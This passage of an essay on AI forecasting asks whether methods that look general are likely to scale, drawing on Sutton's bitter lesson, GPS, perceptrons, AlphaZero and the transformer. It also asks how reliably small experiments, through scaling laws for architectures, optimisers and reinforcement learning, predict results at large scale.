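The forecaster also has to decide which methods count as general, and specialists have disagreed about this even in Sutton's own cases. The defeated chess researchers complained that brute-force search was not a general strategy. In September 2025 Sutton told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that the field used to call search and learning "weak methods" because they relied only on general principles, while methods full of human knowledge were "strong". The generality of search and learning is much easier to see as an advantage now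 that they have succeeded. Sutton's essay also covers only successful methods, so it doesn't show how many general-looking methods failed.

Sutton makes modest claims for the lesson as a forecasting tool. He told Patel that it is an observation about seventy years of history and need not hold for the next seventy.

### Whether language models follow the lesson

Large language models are the most important case and the hardest to classify. Many researchers regard them as the lesson's greatest success, because their loss falls predictably as compute grows. Sutton is less sure. He told Patel that the models clearly use massive computation, but that they also use a great deal of human knowledge, in the form of the text they learn from. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If they do, he says, language models will be another example of a method that relied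 on human knowledge and was overtaken.

Rogers traces the ambiguity to Sutton's essay, where he wrote about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system and left open whether knowledge in the training data counts. His examples from games hide the problem, because a chess program can generate unlimited data by playing, all of it equally reliable. Text, by contrast, exists only because someone wrote it, and its quality depends on why they did. Rogers argues that scaling has therefore made language models more dependent on human knowledge. She compares choosing training text to suit particular benchmarks with writing rules by hand. Developers used to write hundreds of patterns, and now they collect hundreds of examples of each. She thinks text generated by models does not solve the problem, because those models depend on the same human sources.

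Reinforcement learning weakens this objection for some tasks. When a model attempts a mathematical problem and a program checks the answer, the model produces new data, much as a chess program does. Amodei says that scores on mathematics contests rise steadily with the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic sees similar trends across many other tasks. Sutton accepts that mathematics resembles Go in this respect, because people know the rules that lead from one step to the next. But he thinks a system must learn the rules of most of the world by acting in it.

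The same training practice can seem to follow the lesson or to violate it. Developers build environments in which models practise using spreadsheets, web browsers and office software. Patel suggested to Amodei that this builds in skills one at a time, which would be unnecessary if the models could learn as people do. Amodei answered that the purpose is breadth, as it was with internet text, and that a model trained on enough different tasks will generalise to others. Researchers could test this by measuring how much such training improves performance on tasks left out of it.

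Patel also asked why language models could not be the starting point for systems that learn from experience. Sutton replied that in every earlier case researchers could have started with human knowledge and then scaled up, but in practice this had always turned out badly. He speculates that people get locked into relying on human knowledge. Karpathy doubts that learning from nothing is practical outside simple, closed worlds such as Go. A newborn zebra can run within about an hour because evolution has supplied most of the ability, and he regards training on internet text as a crude substitute for evolution. He calls language models "practically" in line with the lesson, though not perfectly.

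All of these people accept some version of the lesson, but they disagree about how far human text can take a model and whether a system that starts from such text can later outgrow it. How the lesson applies depends on the answers. *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (The Tech, 2026) quotes Sutton as saying at MIT that "we just have to see" whether another approach will supersede language models. The lesson will have held if one does, but if none does, its admirers will still point to the compute that language models absorbed, so a developer can't use the lesson to decide which method to back.

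In July 2026, Sutton left the programmer John Carmack's company Keen to build an AI that learns in real time (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). His proposed design, OaK, has agents set problems for themselves and learn from trying to solve them. He told his MIT audience that he had no large-scale examples to show, chiefly because nobody can yet make neural networks learn continually without losing what they knew or their ability to learn. OaK is designed to be more general than a language model, but there is far less evidence that it scales. Also in July 2026, Sutton said that AGI might take another five, ten or even twenty years (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*). Amodei, who is scaling language models with reinforcement learning, gives a 90% chance that within ten years AI will amount to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center".

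## Why generality is an unreliable sign

A method can be general in its design, in what it can already do, or in the breadth of the idea behind it, and it can have any one of these properties without the others. Sutton's OaK counts as general because its design assumes nothing about any particular subject. A language model counts as general because it can already translate, write code and answer legal questions. When someone says that AGI "just needs" learning from experience, they are naming a broad idea that could be carried out in many ways, of which OaK would be one.

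### Three meanings of "general"

A method is *general in design* if it can work on many subjects without changes to its basic procedure. It is *general in results* if it has already succeeded at many different tasks. A *general idea*, such as search, memory or self-play, covers many possible methods, some far more capable than others.

People easily confuse different meanings of "general". They see that nothing ties a method to chess and conclude that it will work outside chess, which nobody has shown. Or they reason that because self-play helped evolution produce intelligence, a particular self-play program is most of the way to intelligence. Pessimists make the same mistake when they reject a whole category of methods because one of them failed. Before anyone has used much compute on a method, people can usually judge only its design and the idea behind it, so early opinions depend heavily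 on these.

### The General Problem Solver

In the 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems using rules of thumb made for symbolic logic. They wanted its successor, the General Problem Solver (GPS), to use the same rules of thumb on many subjects. They explained how in *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer* (Computers and Automation, 1959).

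The General Problem Solver (GPS) compared the current state of a problem with the goal, picked the most important difference and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If it could not yet apply that operation, it treated the obstacle as a smaller problem and applied the same method to it. Newell, Shaw and Simon give the example of a parent taking a son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce. The car needs a new battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent can reach the shop by telephone.

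They called GPS general because this procedure was separate from the subject matter. For logic, they gave it twelve operations, six kinds of difference, a ranking of the differences and a table of which differences each operation affected. With another set of definitions, GPS could attempt trigonometry. Its proof that (tan + cot) sin cos = 1 involved 33 goals and subgoals.

Those definitions hid the weakness. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) points out that a programmer had to formulate each problem before GPS could begin. Someone planning a trip across the country must first see that tickets, money and location matter and that most other facts do not. Laird and Rosenbloom consider this insight key to solving any problem, and with GPS it always came from a person. More compute would have let GPS search further through a problem that someone had already formulated, but would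 not have helped it formulate one.

GPS's method of working back from differences became a staple of AI planning programs. Newell himself focused increasingly on the limitations that kept such programs from becoming a general theory of mind, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997). But the name had raised larger hopes. C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* quotes a 1976 essay in which the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that the name "caused everybody a lot of needless excitement and distraction" and suggested "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

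By about 1970 some researchers had come to see generality as a warning. In *On Generality and Problem Solving*, Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg quote Newell's 1969 remark that the more general a method is, the less powerful it is. Their program DENDRAL worked out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments that form when an electron beam breaks the molecule up. In its most general form, DENDRAL listed every chemically plausible structure and tested each one against the spectrum. But the lists soon grew too long, since there are 8 possible non-ringed amines with four carbon atoms and 1,238 with ten. Feigenbaum and his colleagues said that rules made specially for amines sped the program up by a factor of as much as 30,000.

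DENDRAL rivalled the best human chemists on some families of molecules but performed like a novice or worse on most of chemistry. Its designers suspected that the real difficulty was acquiring expert rules, which a faster computer would not have supplied.

### Perceptrons and neural networks

Neural networks also looked general, and two of their best-known critics counted this against them. An early example was the *perceptron*, which Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958. It computed many simple features of an image, multiplied each by an adjustable weight, and answered "yes" if the sum passed a threshold. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) say it became popular as a "general-purpose learning machine" because people pictured the brain as a loosely organised, randomly connected network of simple parts. As many as a hundred groups may have experimented with such machines.

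Perceptrons did well on very simple problems but quickly got worse as the problems became harder. Larger machines and longer runs usually made little difference, so the evidence of the time suggested that perceptrons did not scale.

Minsky and Papert also proved that some perceptrons could never do certain tasks. Suppose each feature covers only a small region of the image, and the machine must decide whether a long figure is in one piece. Some broken figures can be joined up by a change at either end, but stay broken if both changes are made. For the machine to be right about the joined figures, either change alone must raise the total above the threshold. No feature covers both ends, so making both changes raises the total by the sum of the two increases, and the machine wrongly outputs "yes".

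Rosenblatt's supporters could point to a theorem that training would eventually find the right weights if any existed. Minsky and Papert replied that a machine could also find them by trying every possible setting, and that the important question was how long learning took. They believed that learning at a useful speed required structure suited to the task, so they expected little from a "quasi-universal" perceptron with features not chosen for any particular task.

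Minsky and Papert also doubted networks with many layers of adjustable weights, which modern networks have. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, they warn of "vacuous generality" and report an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That is a little harsh, because Minsky and Papert asked researchers to test the judgment in the sentence where they gave it, and in the next they allowed that someone might find a powerful theorem about training such networks.

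Their proofs about perceptrons remain correct, but many people took them as a reason to abandon neural networks, judging a whole category by its simplest members. Multilayer networks needed a workable training method and much more data and compute before they overtook their rivals in fields such as vision. Someone who backed neural networks in 1969 because they were general would have been wrong about the machines then available and would have waited some forty years to be proved right about the category.

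### AlphaZero and the transformer

DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with one method. The title of the 2017 preprint that introduced it called the method a "General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm". It was general compared with Deep Blue's chess features, but all three games have two players, exact rules, no hidden information and a definite result. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself because a computer can simulate a move almost instantly and the rules determine who has won. A company that wanted to train an AI negotiator this way would have no such rules to give it.

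The transformer looked much narrower. *Attention is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) presented it as a better way to convert one sequence into another and reported experiments on two translation tasks. The three reviews that the conference published (NIPS, 2017) were all favourable. One reviewer found none of the individual techniques strikingly new but predicted an almost immediate effect on language processing. Another noted an improvement of about one point in BLEU, a score that compares a machine's translation with human ones. None of the three discussed uses beyond language.

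The inventors were more ambitious and wrote that they planned to try the transformer on images, audio and video. Developers have since used it for all three and for predicting the shapes of proteins. The best early clue, however, came from the first reviewer, who praised the transformer for removing the step-by-step bottleneck in training. That change had little to do with breadth, but it later allowed developers to scale the transformer up.

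These cases fall into all four cells of a table that compares how a method looked at the time with what happened later:

| | Scaled | Did not scale |
|---|---|---|
| **Looked general** | Multilayer neural networks; AlphaZero, within board games | GPS; the perceptron |
| **Looked narrow** | The transformer | DENDRAL's rules, outside a few chemical families |

Some of the table's placements are debatable. Minsky and Papert thought the generality of multilayer networks was empty, and the transformer's inventors saw more in it than its reviewers did. The table also can't give a success rate, because its cases are famous ones rather than a random sample. But the cases do refute any simple rule that methods which look general will scale and narrow-looking ones won't.

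### "We just need X"

AlphaZero is the main example in Benson-Tilsen's criticism of a common argument for early AGI. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* describes people who say that "we just need X", and that X combined with existing methods will be enough to reach AGI. Their candidates for X include memory, continual learning, sparsity and networks that modify their own weights. For self-play, they argue that today's algorithms can learn anything with enough data and that self-play produces unlimited data, so AGI should arrive soon.

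Benson-Tilsen objects that removing an obstacle does not provide a design. Even if nothing prevents a bridge from holding weight, engineers still have to work out how the structure will carry the load.

Benson-Tilsen also objects to how people tend to credit a working version of something, such as self-play, with the power of the whole category when researchers publish it. AlphaZero's self-play, for example, is much simpler than the kind children engage in. He compares this mistake to the politician's syllogism, which treats the need to act as a reason to do whatever is proposed.

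McDermott made fun of a related habit in his 1976 essay. In Ireson-Paine's summary, a researcher identifies the shortcomings of version I of a program and then acts as though version II already existed, which discourages others from doing the work.

Kokotajlo replied to Benson-Tilsen that things which grow often succeed unless something blocks them. Animal breeders, for example, get results without understanding much biology. Benson-Tilsen answers that breeders select from animals that evolution has already refined, while AI developers have no comparable stock. He would expect AGI substantially sooner if developers were working with emulations of human brains. This answer is weaker if Karpathy is right that training on internet text achieves some of what evolution did, because a trained language model would then give developers some of the stock they lack.

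Another defence is that so many people are trying to build AGI that someone will supply whatever is missing. Benson-Tilsen calls it an accounting mistake to use this argument to show that the necessary understanding already exists, since it counts future discoveries as present knowledge. He is right, but the argument can still be useful to a forecaster, who has to estimate when someone will have that understanding even if no one has it now.

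His central claim, that most instances of a category are not the most powerful ones, is almost true by definition. Its importance depends on how much an early instance can improve. Early language models produced barely coherent sentences. With better architectures and far more compute, the same idea of predicting text led to systems that write software. A forecaster who saw one of those early models could not have inferred how powerful text prediction could become, but would also have been wrong to dismiss the idea.

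### Hindsight selection

Histories of AI make generality look like a better sign than it is, because they concentrate on methods that succeeded. Suppose that researchers propose 100 methods and 5 of them scale. If 4 of those 5 looked general beforehand, as did 30% of the other 95, then only about 12% of the methods that looked general scaled.

| | Looked general | Did not look general | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
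| Scaled | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Did not scale | 28.5 | 66.5 | 95 |
| Total | 32.5 | 67.5 | 100 |

A developer choosing a method needs to know how likely a general-looking method is to scale. Of the 32.5 methods that looked general, 4 scaled, so the chance is 4/32.5, or about 12%. For a method that did not look general, the chance is 1/67.5, or about 1.5%. A historian who studies only the successes will find that four out of five looked general and may conclude that generality predicts success.

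In this example, a general-looking method is about eight times as likely to scale as one that does not look general, but a developer who backs one will still fail about seven times out of eight. If the developer could draw independently from a large pool with the same proportions, it would take six general-looking methods to have a better than even chance of including one that scales, compared with 47 methods that did not look general. Using the sign can therefore save a laboratory a lot of money on experiments, but it does not identify which method will scale. A developer who considered only general-looking methods would also miss one success in five.

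The 80% must describe how successful methods looked before they succeeded, which people may misremember. If only half had looked general beforehand, 2.5 of the 31 general-looking methods would scale (8%), compared with 2.5 of the 69 others (3.6%). Looking general would then roughly double a method's chances instead of multiplying them by eight. Documents written before the outcome was known, such as the NIPS reviews, are therefore better evidence than later recollections.

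### Breadth of results as evidence

Defenders of the sign can reply that generality is more reliable when a method has already succeeded at many tasks than when it only has a general design. Suppose that 5 in 100 methods scale, and that 60% of those that scale and 5% of those that don't have succeeded at many tasks. Then about 39% of the methods with that record would scale. That is three times the figure for methods that only looked general, but still less than an even chance.

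These numbers are also invented, but the reply is sound within limits. One limit is that the tasks may be more alike than they seem. GPS solved a variety of problems, but only after someone had expressed each one as objects and operations, so its successes were weak evidence of how it would handle problems that nobody had expressed that way.

Language models raise a similar question on a much larger scale. A 2024 essay, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, asks whether they can reason carefully, step by step, in unfamiliar situations. The models of the time could solve many mathematical and scientific problems and write decent code. But they did badly at planning how to rearrange coloured blocks, and failed almost completely when researchers disguised the wording of the problem. They may have succeeded at the other tasks because their training text contained many similar examples.

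The tests also had faults. Some of the disguised problems replaced ordinary words with strings of random characters, which would have confused people too. A reader of the essay found that another planning test included a problem with no apparent solution. Later in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on both the plain and the disguised block problems, and the essay's author became more inclined to think that language models can reason generally. But OpenAI had trained o1-preview to reason at length before answering, so its success does not show that making the older models larger would have been enough.

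A greater problem for forecasters is that breadth of results, though better evidence than breadth of design, often appears too late to identify an advance early. According to the same essay, models such as GPT-3 generalised so well that they surprised almost everyone, and its author knew of nobody who had predicted that a model trained mostly on English would learn to translate. People discovered this breadth only after OpenAI had paid for the training. The 2017 transformer, which had results on two translation tasks, would have failed a test of demonstrated breadth, and so would the neural networks of 1969.

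### Whether human intelligence is general

Some researchers reject the usual standard for generality, which is human ability. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence is specialised for the tasks that mattered in evolution, and that people feel general because they do not notice what they cannot do. For example, Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is weak compared with an ordinary chess program. They also think it is circular to define generality by what humans can do and then present humans as the model of it.

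Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. They think the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that real people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

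Much of this dispute is about the meaning of a word. A forecaster who defines AGI by the jobs it can do, as the Forecasting Research Institute does, can agree that humans are specialised without changing the forecast. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no learning algorithm is best for every problem. But the theorem covers all possible problems, including those with no pattern to learn. The problems people care about share a lot of structure, so one method can still do well on many of them.

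Their argument matters more when someone cites the brain as proof that a general design leads to general ability. Minsky and Papert answered this point in 1969, saying that people are born with highly structured brains, grow up in cultures that guide their learning, and take years to become versatile. If they are right, the brain shows that a system with many built-in assumptions can acquire broad abilities, and it doesn't particularly support methods that start with few.

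## How far small experiments predict large-scale results

A laboratory can try to predict whether a method will scale by training small models with it, measuring how their performance changes with size and extending the trend. If this always worked, nobody would need generality as a clue, and the claim that people learn about scaling only by scaling would be false. Many researchers distrust small experiments, but recent work suggests that they distrust them too much when the experiments test changes to a model's design.

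### Fitting a curve and extending it

To fit a scaling law, researchers train models of several sizes, record the best loss at each size and find the constants that make a formula fit those losses best. They usually use the formula Ho and colleagues started from, L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β, where L is the loss, E is the irreducible loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If they split each compute budget C between parameters and tokens to minimize loss, the reducible loss, L − E, is proportional to C^-k, where k = αβ/(α + β). If α and β are both 0.3, k is 0.15.

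Next, researchers test the curve by training a somewhat larger model that they don't include in the fit. If its loss is close to the curve, they extend the curve to sizes they can't afford to test.

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveys more than 50 papers on scaling trends. Most omitted details needed to reproduce their fits, and small choices about the formula or the training set-up could change a paper's conclusions. Scaling laws fitted to models with fewer than about 100 million parameters seemed especially unreliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem with those models was poor tuning.

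A model's *hyperparameters* are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, the best losses formed no recognisable curve. With 16, the losses were still too noisy for a reliable fit, and with 64, a curve appeared but extrapolated poorly. With 256, the law was accurate.

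Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting a model's parameters all produced reasonable laws. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared error on the largest models by 98%, but a rough law appeared even without this step.

Small models need a lot of tuning because good settings are rarer for them than for large models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four combinations at random has a 28% chance of finding one that good for the smaller model (1 − 0.921^4) and a 73% chance for the larger. Reaching 73% with the smaller model takes 16 tries. A scaling law needs good runs at every size, usually much closer to the best than 0.1 bits, so the number of tries soon reaches the hundreds.

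Such searches are still feasible. If data grows in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

### Where to put the normalization layers

Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on the question of where a transformer should apply *normalization*, which had taken the field about three years to settle. Normalization rescales the numbers passing through the model, and a transformer does it repeatedly. The model is built from blocks, each of which adds its output to its input. The original 2017 design normalized the sum, an arrangement now called post-norm. In 2018, Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli tried to make training more stable by normalizing the input to each block instead, which is called pre-norm.

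An influential 2019 study favoured pre-norm in most settings but post-norm for translation between languages with plenty of data. Most researchers accepted pre-norm only after a theoretical analysis in 2020 explained why it made the start of training easier. The choice matters because moving the normalization step gave the largest saving in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations. Pre-norm helps most in deep models, which are expensive to train, so small experiments might miss its advantage.

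Lourie and colleagues trained 1,151 post-norm models and 384 pre-norm ones, with 4, 34 or 134 million parameters. By the conversion above, all 1,535 runs took less compute than five runs with a billion parameters.

Lourie and colleagues first checked whether they had found the best settings. Near the optimum, losses from a random search should follow a known statistical distribution. Pre-norm's losses readily followed it, but post-norm's did so only among the very best runs. Pre-norm also became much easier to tune as models grew, while many of the larger post-norm models still clustered around a worse loss. Models with equal loss had similar accuracy on simple tests regardless of design, so loss was a fair way to compare them. The researchers then fitted a scaling law for each design to the two smaller model sizes and checked it at 134 million parameters. Pre-norm's law fitted very well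 and post-norm's reasonably well, and pre-norm scaled better over the range they tested.

Beyond that range, the predicted winner depended on whether the two designs were assumed to have the same irreducible loss, E. With a shared E, pre-norm stayed ahead, but with separate values the curves crossed at some untested size and post-norm came out ahead. A shared value is plausible because E is supposed to reflect how unpredictable text is, which doesn't depend on where a model normalizes. But a design might also have its own lower limit on loss.

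Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm, partly because post-norm had been harder to tune at every stage. Their choice agrees with the field's answer, which they already knew. Someone running the same experiments in 2018 would have had to decide which of the two extrapolations to believe.

### Why extrapolation magnifies small errors

Two formulas can both fit small-scale results well but predict different winners at larger scale. In an invented example, a researcher trains methods A and B with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute (C). A's losses follow 1.5 + 2 × C^-0.15. B's losses fit 1 + 2.5 × C^-0.11 and 1.5 + 2 × C^-0.149 almost equally well, and the second formula has the same irreducible loss as A's.

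| Compute | A | B, with its own irreducible loss | B, with A's irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.500 | 3.500 | 3.500 |
| 10 | 2.916 | 2.941 | 2.919 |
| 100 | 2.502 | 2.506 | 2.507 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.752 | 1.547 | 1.755 |

Over the tested range, the two fits for B differ by at most 0.022, or less than 1%. Imperfect tuning could easily hide a difference that small. At a million units the fits differ by 0.21, and B beats A in only one of them. In small models, a low floor with a shallow slope looks much like a higher floor with a steeper slope. With enough compute, the reducible part of the loss almost disappears, leaving a comparison between two estimates of the floor.

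Lourie and colleagues found the same effect when they fitted laws to separate samples of runs with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves were similar near the data, but the fitted values of E varied widely. They trust the law most near the sizes they tested, and advise against picking a method only because it has the lowest extrapolated loss.

Their successful test went from 34 million to 268 million parameters, a factor of about 8 in size and 64 in compute. At twenty tokens per parameter, extending the curve from the 268-million-parameter model to a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take a further factor of more than 100,000 in compute.

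### Disagreements about optimisers

Larger experiments can still leave the trend in doubt, as they have for an optimiser called Muon. Muon works on whole matrices of parameters at once, whereas AdamW adjusts each parameter separately. Wen and colleagues found that Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as models grew. They fitted a scaling law to 16 runs and used it to predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a model with 7 billion parameters.

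Results from larger models cast doubt on that prediction. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW at all four sizes from 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports lower loss and better stability in a 30-billion-parameter language model trained with large batches, which use a lot of data for each update. Neither experiment tests the prediction directly, because the first used models that generate images rather than text and the second used batch sizes that particularly suit Muon.

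An optimizer that reaches a lower loss may still not save time. In the diffusion experiments, AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less wall-clock time because each Muon step took longer. A compute-equivalent gain measured in training steps can therefore overstate how much time a laboratory would save.

Many apparent gains come from comparing a new method with a badly tuned old one. Wen and colleagues took a widely copied training recipe from GPT-3 and changed only the learning rate. This doubled the training speed of a model with 100 million parameters, matching the speedup claimed for several new optimisers.

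*Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a variant of Muon and finds that comparisons without proper tuning exaggerated its benefit about tenfold. They also got the trend wrong, showing an advantage that shrank as models grew, when the small advantage that remained after tuning increased. The evidence for this increase is tentative because it comes from three model sizes, the largest with only 94 million parameters.

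Rankings can also change with the amount of data. Wen and colleagues found the optimiser Muon best when models trained on one to four times the Chinchilla amount of data, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. Rankings sometimes reversed during a single run, as the learning rate fell. A fair test therefore requires finished runs and roughly the ratio of data to parameters that the large model will have.

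Researchers also need a suitable rule for adjusting an optimiser's settings as models grow, and a rule that suits one optimiser may not suit another. When Qiu and colleagues adjusted Muon's settings using a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's advantage fell to less than 1.1× at 1.4 billion parameters.

### Reinforcement learning

Loss on text falls smoothly enough with scale that researchers debate differences in the second decimal place. Reinforcement learning is less regular, and researchers have spent less time studying how it scales. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour) to study this scaling. They trained language models mainly on mathematical problems and measured the pass rate, the share of answers that were correct, on 1,000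 problems held out from training.

The pass rate can't exceed 100%, and it followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the initial pass rate, and A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches as compute increases. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. A higher B or a lower C_mid makes a method improve faster but doesn't raise its ceiling.

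Two of their fits show how an early comparison can mislead. With a batch size of 768, A was 0.610, B was 1.92 and C_mid was 2,542 GPU-hours. With a batch size of 2,048, A was 0.645, B was 1.70 and C_mid was 10,909 GPU-hours. By the formula, the small batch has made 70% of its eventual gain after 4,000 GPU-hours, and the large batch only 15%. After 100,000 GPU-hours, both have made nearly all of their gains, and the large batch has the higher pass rate.

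Letting the model write longer answers similarly slowed early progress but raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645. The ranking of complete training recipes from different laboratories also changed as compute grew.

Khatri and colleagues fitted a sigmoid curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and accurately predicted the next 50,000. They did the same for a larger model, fitting the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicting up to 45,000. The choice of a sigmoid mattered, because a power law fitted to the same part of the first run put the ceiling on the pass rate at 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. The sigmoid put it at 0.645, and the actual pass rate levelled off near 0.65.

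These extrapolations are by a factor of two to three and start late in each run. According to the fitted formula, the first model had already made 93% of its eventual gain after 50,000 GPU-hours, and the larger model had made 90% after 16,000. It is harder to estimate the ceiling while most of the gain is still to come.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody can reliably predict large-scale results from small experiments unless the runs are long enough to show performance levelling off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that its forecasts varied in reliability with the training problems and the subject tested.

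Shen and colleagues trained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. A model's loss before reinforcement learning predicted how well it solved the puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text followed the same pattern. If this holds more widely, a laboratory could use the loss from the first stage of training to forecast performance after the second, but only for a reinforcement-learning method it had already studied.

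Some methods break down before they reach a ceiling. Khatri and colleagues' starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the earlier results would not have predicted this. Another method, GSPO, sometimes collapsed mid-training. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint let an 8-billion-parameter model recover, but a much larger one kept collapsing. Answers that ran past the length limit were one useful warning sign, since training usually became unstable once they made up 10% to 15% of the model's answers.

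Not every task has a simple scaling law. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted accurate laws for agents playing the survival game Craftax, but the best performance for a given amount of compute did not follow a single trend throughout training. The paper argues that there is no scaling law for arbitrary reinforcement-learning environments.

### Predicting abilities as well as loss

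An AGI forecaster needs to know what a model will be able to do, and a prediction of its loss doesn't provide that. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier set of experiments. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

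*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) reported the earlier experiments, though its title suggests the opposite conclusion. It fitted its law to the average error over 17 tasks, and an average can change smoothly even when results on the individual tasks do not. The average can therefore be used to predict whether a model will be generally better, but not whether it will be able to do a particular job.

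The 39% is also specific to those models and tests. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared results on ten of the tasks with those from another study and found that three tasks behaved differently. Accuracy on a test of common sense rose and fell in one study and improved steadily in the other, which used a different number of answer choices.

Several groups have since reported better predictions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that accuracy scales predictably when researchers fit it directly to training compute instead of going through loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to extend a model's past results. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests forecasts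 over an 18-fold increase in compute. Some of the irregularity that Lourie, Hu and Cho found may therefore come from the forecasting methods, a possibility they acknowledge.

Small experiments can miss sudden improvements that come with more compute. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained small transformers on ten tasks with exact solutions, such as adding binary numbers and searching a network. On six of them, the loss barely improved over a wide range of compute and then dropped quickly. A researcher who stopped before the drop would have thought the method useless.

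The models were learning during that stretch, however. Naidu and colleagues could detect the carried digits of an addition inside the network before its answers improved. When they erased this information from a trained model, its loss rose from less than a billionth to about 0.03. Looking inside a model might reveal progress that doesn't show up in its loss, but the researchers knew what to look for because the steps of addition are already known. Nobody has a comparable list of steps for running a company or doing original research.

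Predicting abilities matters less when choosing between two designs. In their 2026 paper, Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their architectures differ. If so, a design that reaches every loss with less compute also reaches every ability with less compute. A laboratory can then identify the better design without knowing what it will eventually be able to do, though a forecaster still needs to know what loss would be low enough for AGI.

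### Which advances a laboratory can screen cheaply

Changes to the architecture or optimiser are the easiest to screen because the laboratory can keep the data and loss the same. By Lourie and colleagues' figures, trying 256 combinations of settings at both 4 million and 34 million parameters takes about a quarter as much compute as one run at a billion parameters. A laboratory could test hundreds of designs this way with a small fraction of the compute needed to train a leading model.

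Small-scale tests would probably have revealed some of the most valuable advances, too. For example, the growing performance gap between LSTMs and transformers was visible in models with fewer than 30 million parameters. These tests are least useful when two designs perform almost equally at small sizes and improve at slightly different rates as they grow, because predicting which will do better at large scale then depends on the extrapolation.

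Changes to the training data are harder to judge. A model trained on simpler text may have a lower loss because the text is easier to predict, so researchers have to test both models on a third collection of text, and the choice of collection can decide which model looks better. In one comparison, Lourie, Hu and Cho looked at how well two training collections, RedPajama and C4, prepared models to answer questions in a conversation. RedPajama seemed better when they measured loss on web text, but C4 seemed better when they measured it on computer code. When the training data differ, models with equal loss may also have different abilities.

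The laboratory can instead measure abilities directly, with mixed success. *DataDecide* (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 collections of text, and checked how well the small models' results predicted which collection was best for the largest models. Predictions for MMLU and ARC, two tests of knowledge and reasoning, took relatively little compute, but results on a test of social understanding were hard to predict at every size. Even a correct choice at a billion parameters may not hold at larger scales, given the reversal between raw and filtered text that Mohri and colleagues found.

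Reinforcement learning needs longer runs, and its results on one model may not carry over to another. Cheng and colleagues trained two models of similar size, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematical problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. A small trial can show that a method improves mathematical performance without showing whether it will make a future model more capable in general.

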